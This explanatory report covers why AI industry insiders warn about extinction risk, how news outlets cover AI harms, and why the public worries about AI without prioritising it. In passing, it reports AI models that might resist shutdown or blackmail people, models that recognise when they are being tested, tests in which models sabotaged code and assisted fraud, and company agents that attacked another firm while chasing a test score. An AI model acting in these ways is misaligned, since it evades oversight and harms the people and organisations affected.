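Anthropic repeated some of these warnings in the legal document it filed in the autumn to sell shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which went public in June, spent 38 of more than 250 pages on risks. Anthropic writes that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or try to blackmail people. It also admits that the whole insurance industry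 might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The page count overstates the attention given to catastrophe, because the 93 pages also cover shortages of computing power, local opposition to data centers and the loss of key staff. Companies that go public commonly list many risks. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. Still, Reuters found that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their product might lead to human extinction, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

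Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess how safe they are. A reassuring test result, including any that Anthropic publishes, is weaker evidence of safety if the model knew it was being tested.

### Whether insiders are more worried than the public

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States the same questions, and it published the results in April 2025. It found the experts through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences.

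| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |

The experts were far more optimistic than the public, but 56% of them and 58% of the public worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far.

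A researcher could be excited about AI in general and still see a real chance of disaster, since none of these questions is about extinction. AI Impacts, a research group in California, asked about extinction directly in autumn 2023. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted. Their median estimate of the chance that AI leads to extinction, or to an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% in most versions of the question and 10% in another. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

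A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would not call it likely. Hubinger might not either, if by "more than 10%" he means something like 15%. But 27% of voters in Jain's poll did call it likely. Their answer was gloomier than the typical AI researcher's, and perhaps gloomier than that of Hubinger, whose estimate was reported around the world in September. The ABC poll does not allow the same comparison because its question was about "high" risk.

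This evidence has limits. A voter who answers "likely" may have thought about the question only briefly, while Hubinger has made it his career. Both surveys of experts are old by the standards of the field, and AI researchers may have become more worried since. Neither Pew nor AI Impacts aimed to sample the staff of the leading companies. Still, given these results, it is hard to argue that AI researchers in general are alarmed and the public is not.

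### Those who disagree

Some well-known figures in the industry reject the warnings, including Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. He thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and have a poor grasp of the physical world. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He argues that engineers will choose AI systems' goals and gradually make the systems safe, as they did with jet engines.

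The Hugging Face attack counts against the last part, since OpenAI's engineers did not choose to have their agents attack another company. LeCun could fairly reply that the attack required no wish to dominate anyone, because the agents were trying to do well on a test.

In 2015, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the danger was too remote to work on usefully. He later said that talk of extinction helps big companies get rules that would burden smaller competitors and people who give their models away. Turner told NDTV that Ng's comparison showed how little fame has to do with good forecasting. That point applies equally to famous people who predict disaster.

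Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called doomsday predictions "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, saying AI would save lives by diagnosing diseases and preventing car crashes. In 2024 he argued that giving models away was safer than letting a few companies control them. By 2025 he was writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and a year later Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter. A company's staff don't necessarily share its chief executive's views. Critics of the warnings also have interests of their own, and strict rules on releasing powerful models would have been expensive for Meta, which gave its models away.

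### Where the habit comes from

Makers of ozone-depleting chemicals disputed the evidence against their products for years. People in the AI industry, by contrast, talk publicly about its risks, partly because the fear of AI is older than the companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that this fear goes back decades and that calling it a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for this century. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped start OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

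Several AI companies were founded because of this fear. OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit to ensure that AI benefited everyone. In 2021, a group who thought OpenAI was not careful enough founded Anthropic, and they tell investors in its prospectus that they did so largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. An employee of such a company who talks about catastrophe is repeating its founding argument, so doing this is less likely to cause trouble with a manager than a similar warning about cars would at a car company.

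Many employees also come from a community that formed around AI risk in the 2000s, on forums such as LessWrong and in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Hubinger used to work at Soares's institute. Victoria Krakovna of Google, who signed the July letter, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. People in these circles routinely argue about the probability of human extinction and revise their estimates in public. The 10% figure that shocked newspaper readers would surprise few of them.

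Academic habits are another reason people in the AI industry discuss its risks publicly. AI companies hired much of their staff from universities, where people make their names by publishing, and a model that lies or cheats makes an interesting paper. Anthropic's researchers have published controlled tests in which models sabotaged code, manipulated information and assisted fraud, findings that companies in most industries would probably send to their lawyers first.

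AI companies have gradually made some of their public reporting on risk routine. Their safety reports on new models, known as system cards, describe what went wrong in testing. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI also began publishing safety frameworks, which set out what dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish such a framework.

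### Why they say it publicly

Many people in the industry seem to believe what they say about AI's risks. Legg and Altman expressed their fears before they had products to sell. Some people have also put their views ahead of money. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI, and Coxon has pledged to donate his shares in Anthropic, according to thezvi, in *AI #195*. But both have left, and the people who stay are harder to judge because their beliefs also suit their financial interests.

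People in the AI industry who warn about its risks usually say they keep building because less careful rivals would take over if they stopped. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026, when it removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. The argument may well be right, but a company that cared only about money would also keep building, so we can't judge whether Anthropic is sincere from the fact that it does.

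The sacrifices companies make when their rivals make none are more informative. OpenAI halted the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer, and Anthropic offered to let evaluators in before anyone else had agreed to. These sacrifices were real but small. The dropped pledge points the other way, as does Anthropic's figure that only about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July, though that figure is hard to interpret because some safety work needs little computing power.

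A more cynical explanation is that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the messaging was "PR and marketing" as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares. If she is right, companies should sound more alarmed in public than in private, and more alarmed as the sale approaches. Coxon claimed that they sound more alarmed in private. The timing of the warnings is weak evidence either way, because the Hugging Face attack happened in the same months and would have alarmed sincere people too.

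Recruitment is probably one reason AI companies talk publicly about risk. Coxon joined Anthropic because he thought it more cautious than OpenAI, and he can't be the only one. Good researchers are scarce, and many would rather work somewhere that shares their worries. A company that attracts worried people by talking about risk will soon have a staff who talk about it sincerely and without encouragement. One could test this explanation by asking new employees why they joined and checking whether more people leave after a company weakens its safety policy.

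Companies may also want to influence the rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that politics moves far too slowly for AI, and Quartz read an earlier essay of his as partly a "positioning statement". An established company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up can't, so it might welcome regulation for selfish reasons. Amodei's September plan raises the same suspicion, because agreements between competitors to limit progress could protect their profits as well as the public. He writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without losing commercial advantage. The best test of a company's motives is whether it supports rules that would hurt it more than its competitors. Rules that apply only to the most advanced developers and exempt start-ups come closest to meeting that description.

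A more mundane explanation for the warnings in the prospectus is that American investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, while listing many risks has almost no downside. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor's journalists tried to guess how Anthropic's lawyers would word the end of civilization as a risk factor. But fear of lawsuits can't explain why Anthropic gave the same warnings for years before it had public shareholders. The State of AI argues that talking about extinction had few consequences for the company in those years, and became a serious matter only when officers and directors had to sign a document that the law requires to be accurate.

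On that view, it is informative that Anthropic kept the warning in its prospectus at all, and that the warning is shorter and drier than what its staff post on X. OpenAI faces the same choice in its own prospectus. It will be a better comparison than SpaceX, which mostly launches rockets and satellites, because its business and legal duties are similar to Anthropic's.

### What employees can't say, and what companies pay for

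The industry's openness has limits, and until 2024 some were written into contracts. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and the company released former employees from the promise. The silence of people who left OpenAI before then is therefore poor evidence that they had no worries.

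In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, The Hill reported. The signatories wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they also wanted protection from retaliation. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and building a dangerous AI model is usually legal.

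California filled part of this gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or handle the risk of serious safety incidents, and it doesn't protect posts on social media. Coxon worked on pretraining and published his warning on X, so the law would probably not have helped him.

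People in the industry also spend money on politics, not always in line with the industry's warnings. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation. It soon campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but lawmakers who hear Altman call for slower development may reasonably wonder which of them to believe. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an American group that supports candidates who want stricter rules and is unconnected to the British research company. The donation is some evidence that Anthropic wants the regulation it asks for, though it doesn't show whether the company's motive is safety or an advantage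 over its competitors.

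## Which AI risks the news covers, and whom it quotes

News stories about the harms of AI mostly cover the economy, deception, privacy and bias. Few mentioned a threat to humanity up to October 2024, when the largest counts end. Journalists get much of their information about AI from the companies that make it. For years this made coverage friendlier to the technology, but it may now be making coverage more alarming, because some of those companies warn about their own products.

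### How a warning becomes a story

Editors generally want stories about something that has just happened, ideally to someone readers have heard of. The claim that AI might one day kill everyone is not new, so news outlets usually cover such a warning only when it is tied to a recent event. Outlets around the world reported Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance is above 10% after he gave it in response to a colleague's resignation from Anthropic. If he had posted it on X without that news, it would probably have received little attention elsewhere.

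The event that prompts a story also affects which risk gets the headline. Anthropic's prospectus gave reporters a reason to write about existential risk, but in stories about an investment. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes research by Xian and colleagues, who found that coverage of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) rises sharply around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. They also found that articles about business were more favourable to the technology than articles about security and regulation. A business reporter may therefore present the same warning quite differently from a politics reporter.

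### Whom journalists quote

In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford examined how the British media covered AI. Nearly 60% of articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. According to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In Canada, researchers found that journalists treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics.

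A small number of people also account for much of the coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites earlier work on Britain and the United States in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. In another sample, of 3,098 articles from four outlets over 11 years, one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200, so a warning that convinces one prolific reporter can get wide coverage.

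In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined whether an article's tone is related to the sources it quotes. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, all published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They recorded several features of each article, including whom it quoted and whether it focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks.

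| Whom the article quotes | Articles | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from a company | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Researcher or engineer outside a company | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Government official or politician | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 21% | 71% |

About three-quarters of the articles quoted someone from a company. Only eight quoted an activist, and seven of those were mainly about costs.

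This doesn't prove that sources determine the tone, because the subject of the story may explain both. A journalist writing about a new product calls the company, and one investigating discrimination calls an activist. Journalists also challenge their sources. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 38% of those in the *New York Times* were still mainly about downsides, compared with 7% of those in the *Wall Street Journal*.

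Across the whole sample, 46% of articles were mainly about benefits and 37% mainly about costs. But the *Wall Street Journal* supplied almost half of the articles and was by far the most positive of the three newspapers. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be about 42% and 40%.

In 2021 and 2022, people at AI companies mostly had good news for reporters. Their chief executives have since signed a statement about extinction, so a press that turns to the industry first for experts can pass on its fears as well as its optimism, and still give little space to outsiders who doubt both. Former employees were already critical voices in 2021 and 2022, and Vicsek and colleagues give the example of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had fired. Jacob Coxon played a similar part in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, whereas Gebru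 wants attention to go to present harms such as bias.

### How researchers count risks

Researchers use content analysis to find out which risks the news covers. They sort a sample of articles into categories and check whether different people, or a person and a computer, would sort them the same way. The largest such study of AI risks is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025).

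The study searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 41 AI-related terms in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, which produced 1,218,058 links. Keeping only national news outlets with a political bias rating left 163,314. Only 42,853 of these, from 27 countries, could be downloaded as text, because most of the others were behind paywalls or no longer online. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then identified and summarised harms in 16,312 of the downloaded articles.

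The researchers started with an existing list of categories based on eight government policies and 16 company policies. The list left out many of the harms that journalists wrote about, so the researchers added 16 categories, including existential risk, which otherwise would not have appeared in the results.

Two of the researchers then independently sorted 1,060 of the summaries. A standard measure of agreement between coders, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement observed, *Dₒ*, with the disagreement that chance would produce, *Dₑ*:

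$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two researchers scored 0.97, which is extremely high.

GPT-4o sorted the remaining summaries, more than 46,000, and was much less reliable. There are two ways for it to go wrong. Recall is the share of the summaries belonging to a category that the model finds, and precision is the share of those it puts there that really belong. The F1 score combines the two:

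$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-4o's F1 score averaged 0.60 over all 12 categories, so Allaham and colleagues reported results only for the six in which its recall was at least 0.70. Suppose 100 summaries are about existential risk, and the model labels 70 of them correctly but also gives that label to 40 summaries about something else. Its recall is 0.70, its precision is 0.64 (70 out of 110), and its F1 score is 0.67. The resulting count of 110 is close to the right total, even though many of the labels are wrong. The percentages are good enough to show that one risk gets several times as much coverage as another, but not to support fine comparisons.

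Even a careful count of articles ignores how prominent each one is and how many people read it. Counts of harms may also treat an article that ridicules the idea of extinction much like one that endorses it. This matters because Vicsek and colleagues found that when "superintelligence" came up at all, journalists tended to criticise the idea as hype. These samples of written articles also exclude podcasts and videos, where many people hear about AI.

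### Which risks get covered

Allaham and colleagues found the following in the 16,312 articles that reported a harm:

| Risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, deception, politics) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (child abuse material, abusive messages) | 8.3% |
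| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can report several harms. Economic risks alone appeared in about 25% of articles, more than three times as many as existential risks did.

The 7.2% comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the 42,853 that the researchers downloaded, so it is not a share of all AI news. Besides extinction, the category includes misaligned AI and loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, so articles that mention the death of all humans must be rarer still.

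Existential risk had a larger share of coverage in Europe and the Middle East (about 9%) than in North America (6.7%) or any other region, and its share was lowest in Africa. The study covers only articles in English, so its European articles probably come largely from Britain and Ireland. Britain hosted the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park during the study period.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, compares six countries in more detail. It uses the same news database and covers the same months as the first study, so it isn't independent confirmation of those findings. It does use a different list of seven broad categories. GPT-4o applied these much better than the first study's categories, with an F1 score of 0.90 on a test sample of 300 harms.

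Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles that reported a harm, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. The share that mentioned deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. British outlets covered misuse slightly more often than socioeconomic and environmental harms. The researchers suggest that South Africa's emphasis may reflect the importance of social justice there. A simpler explanation is that the country has one of the highest unemployment rates in the world, which gives its news outlets a clear reason to cover a technology that might replace workers.

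This study counts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that appeared in 20% of American articles. The category also includes chatbots with weak safeguards, so the 20% figure greatly overstates coverage of catastrophic risk. Much of the difference between 20% and 7.2% comes from how the researchers categorized risks.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects news reports of particular events involving AI. Its monitor covers AI hazards, which could lead to harm, and AI incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development or use causes actual harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some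 themes make up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go.

According to the web page of the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if AI news as a whole is growing faster. Such a monitor will always be better at tracking present harms than extinction, which can appear in it only as a hazard. It also misses harms that no journalist hears about. Atherton, of the similar AI Incident Database, told TIME that all the reporting in the world captures only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI has harmed.

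### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets wrote about existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%). The figure was much higher for right-leaning outlets in Australia and its neighbours, at 23.1%, but the sample contains very few articles from them, and three articles out of 13 would give that percentage.

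The six-country study looks more closely at American outlets:

| Risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but the two groups focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets reported that chatbots favoured left-wing sources and that Google's Gemini had depicted the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a facial recognition error. The two groups also differed on misuse, which could mean a government plot to "make AI woke" in right-leaning outlets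 and the spread of far-right propaganda in left-leaning ones.

The share of coverage about socioeconomic harm was highest in centre-right outlets, at 40.2%, so it doesn't decline steadily from left to right. The right-leaning group is small, with roughly 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

When these outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, those on the right focused on extinction and loss of control over civilisation, and those on the left on unreliable products. Yet in the ABC poll of October 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. One would expect the reverse if people simply adopted the concerns covered by outlets on their own side. But the articles date from 2022 to 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and right-leaning outlets may have changed their tone since Donald Trump began to call such warnings a hoax. Many voters on both sides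 also get their news elsewhere.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Leading American newspapers rarely mentioned existential risk in the year before ChatGPT. It came up in only a few of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, and mass unemployment came up in just five. The most common criticism, made in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work very well.

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed this quickly. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. They used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. For example, the word "warning" indicates a situation with a speaker and a topic. They then selected the labels related to danger, including weapons, crime and deception.

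The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% afterwards. Some of this increase could come from longer discussions of AI, because the average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times afterwards, which gave the software more chances to find a danger. But danger labels also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels, which longer discussions can't explain. The share of labels for warnings tripled.

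A sentence about AI that catches criminals could also get a danger label, so these percentages don't mean that almost half of the articles called AI dangerous. Two people read 400 of the sentences to see what they said. They judged that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. Specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams account for part of the increase. The share of sentences about vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% according to one reader and from 16% to 30.5% according to the other.

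The number of articles grew faster than the share with danger labels. The monthly average across the 18 sites rose from 132 to 842, so articles with a danger label rose from about 50 a month to about 377. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true growth could be smaller. Quoted statements and mentions of company heads and politicians also became more common, which fits the idea that prominent people were bringing the warnings into the news. The sample ends on May 31, 2023, a day after the Statement on AI Risk came out, so it misses nearly all the coverage of that statement.

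Opinion pages may give long-term risks more space than news pages do. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion articles about AI published in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They judged that 11 were about long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential dangers, 31 were about short-term risk, and 32 had no central argument about risk. Both kinds of risk article became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, but short-term ones increased much more.

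Academics wrote eight of the 11 Swedish articles on long-term risk, and people with jobs in both universities and industry wrote two. Only one of the 15 articles by people in industry alone was about long-term risk, and none of the 14 by politicians was. Academic computer scientists contributed to 15 articles, none of which made long-term risk the main argument. In the United States, by contrast, prominent AI developers have led the warnings. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 Swedish articles, so the country's figures would look quite different if he had taken up another subject.

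### Whether the press exaggerates extinction risk or neglects it

Some people in computing think journalists are obsessed with killer robots. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, once called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI panic", in which journalists emphasize possible extinction and so divert attention from discrimination, inequality and the environmental harm AI causes.

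Weiss-Blatt's claim is wrong about quantity for the period these studies cover. In the 27-country study, societal risks got about seven times as many articles as existential ones, and discrimination alone got nearly twice as many. There is also little sign that stories about extinction crowded out the others, because coverage of short-term harms grew at the same time. The claim holds up better for the environment, which got only about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk.

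Her complaint could still be right about prominence, because a few dramatic front pages can shape people's impressions more than hundreds of routine reports about privacy, and these counts don't measure that. The growing number of sentences about unspecified threats also partly supports the charge of alarmism. Readers who are told that AI is "dangerous", but not how, have little reason to prefer one remedy to another.

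The press has covered AI extinction risk, although people who take it seriously tend to complain that the press neglects it. By a rough calculation, the 277 outlets that passed Allaham and colleagues' filters published about 4,500 articles on existential risk in 34 months, or about one per outlet every two months. This assumes that the articles they couldn't download were like those they could. At that rate, someone who read one newspaper and skipped a few pages could easily have missed the subject.

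Whether one article every two months is too little depends on how likely one thinks extinction is, which content analysis cannot measure. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance at about 5%, and someone who agrees could reasonably find this coverage absurdly low for a danger to everyone alive, though someone who thinks the chance is zero would find it excessive. The claim that journalists kept the danger from the public is harder to defend, since a third of Americans now see a high risk of extinction, although some of them may have got the idea from films or friends.

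João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as inevitable while leaving open how it would turn out. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of big technology companies and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. He has a point, because a newspaper can report the risk of extinction on its front page and still leave readers thinking that nobody could stop the machines that would cause it.

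All the article counts above end by October 2024, so they don't include coverage of the Hugging Face attack or the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. The mix of risks in the news has probably changed a good deal since then. Environmental harm made up less than 2% of the coverage in the 27-country study, yet two years later AI data centers were a major factor for over half of American voters, many of whom had presumably read about the water and electricity these buildings use. Coverage of existential risk may have grown just as fast. Allaham and colleagues' method would be easy to repeat on articles published since July 2026. The OECD's monitor still collects reports of incidents, though it was not built to count warnings.

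## Why people can worry about advanced AI without making it a priority

About a third of Americans see a high risk that AI will lead to human extinction, but hardly anyone names AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. Researchers and campaigners have proposed many explanations. Several of them are reasons not to worry about AI, so they can't explain why people who worry about it still rank it low.

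### Dread and unfamiliarity

It is fairly easy to explain why people worry about advanced AI. In the 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate hazards such as nuclear power, cars and pesticides on a series of scales to find out what makes a hazard seem risky, a method known as the psychometric approach. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) described two groups of qualities that affect these judgments, dread and unfamiliarity. People feel most dread about hazards that are uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many at once. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood by science. People thought hazards that scored higher on dread were riskier and wanted the government to regulate them more strictly.

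*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) applied the approach to 1,004 risks, including AI. Ratings on nine scales accounted for about 82% of the variation in how risky people, on average, thought each one was. The scales did not divide cleanly into Slovic's two groups, because how new or unknown a risk seemed was correlated with dread at least as strongly as with the second group.

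An AI that escapes human control would score high on nearly all of these scales. People would not have chosen the risk and could not control it individually. It is also unprecedented and might kill everyone at once. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) points out that a technology usually seems safer when people find it useful, but the ABC poll found that Americans don't expect much from AI.

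The psychometric approach predicts strong worry about AI, which matches the polls. But it doesn't address salience, so it can't explain why AI ranks low among people's priorities.

### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how far away a risk feels in time, place, likelihood or social connection. The usual theory is that people think about distant events abstractly, and that abstract dangers arouse less emotion and less urge to act.

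In *What's scaring people about AI*, Travis M. reports some evidence of social distance from an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans. Forty-three percent worried more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% worried more about themselves. Participants also rated their concern about 16 possible problems. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and superintelligence ranked 13th. This looks like an effect of distance, since fake videos and scam calls already exist. However, the scores for 4th to 15th place were so close that their order could easily be chance, and the average participant was still more than "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence.

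People also think extinction is less likely than other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated existential risks as less likely to occur within ten years than immediate ones, such as bias and misinformation. Because the question covered only ten years, someone who expects a catastrophe in thirty years could have given the same answer.

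Distance can't fully explain this, because a risk that feels remote should worry people less, as well as rank lower. A person who fears for society more than for herself could still make AI a priority, since political scientists have long found that American voters respond more to the state of the national economy than to their own finances.

### Insensitivity to the number of victims

People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In an experiment from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. People told that 2,000 birds were at risk offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. Critics replied that the questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of all the birds, which was about 2% or less in every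 version, so the answers may have been more careful than they look.

In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Some philosophers think that going from 80% to 100% is far worse than going from zero to 80%, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. About a quarter of participants agreed when they read a plain version of the question, but about three-quarters agreed when they read that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future. People seem able to care about future generations, but many don't think of them unless someone brings them up.

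Hoes and Gilardi found something similar for AI. Their participants rated how significant each outcome would be if it happened, and gave existential risks about the same score as immediate ones. These scores don't necessarily mean that participants thought the end of humanity would be no worse than biased software, because the scale only went up to 10. A person who gave misinformation an 8 had just two points left for extinction.

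This insensitivity to scale could explain why voters do not rank extinction far above every other issue. It less easily explains why they rank AI below most issues, because even a disaster that killed only thousands of people would be serious to them.

### How people react to warnings of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues think that talking about extinction puts people off. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress unrealistic, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own experience.

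The evidence for these barriers is uneven. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who think about death defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. Many Labs 4, a project in which 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, failed to reproduce the effect, though some of the theory's supporters dispute the analysis. The second fits poorly with the polls in which almost two-thirds of Americans say AI is developing too fast, although people can believe that and still underestimate the speed of development. The third resembles psychological distance and has the same weaknesses.

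Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best and messages about extinction did worst, though among people aged 18 to 24 extinction came fourth of the six themes.

One theme has to come last in such a test, even if all six would persuade people to act. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular sentence can lower a theme's average, and a single line about an AI therapist made the mental health score much lower. The respondents were choosing sentences on a screen, and liking a sentence may not lead someone to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

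*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction at much greater length. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

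The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, which sounds dramatic, but it moved by only one range. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people did not change their answer. The less people had heard about the subject before, the more likely they were to raise their estimate:

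| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

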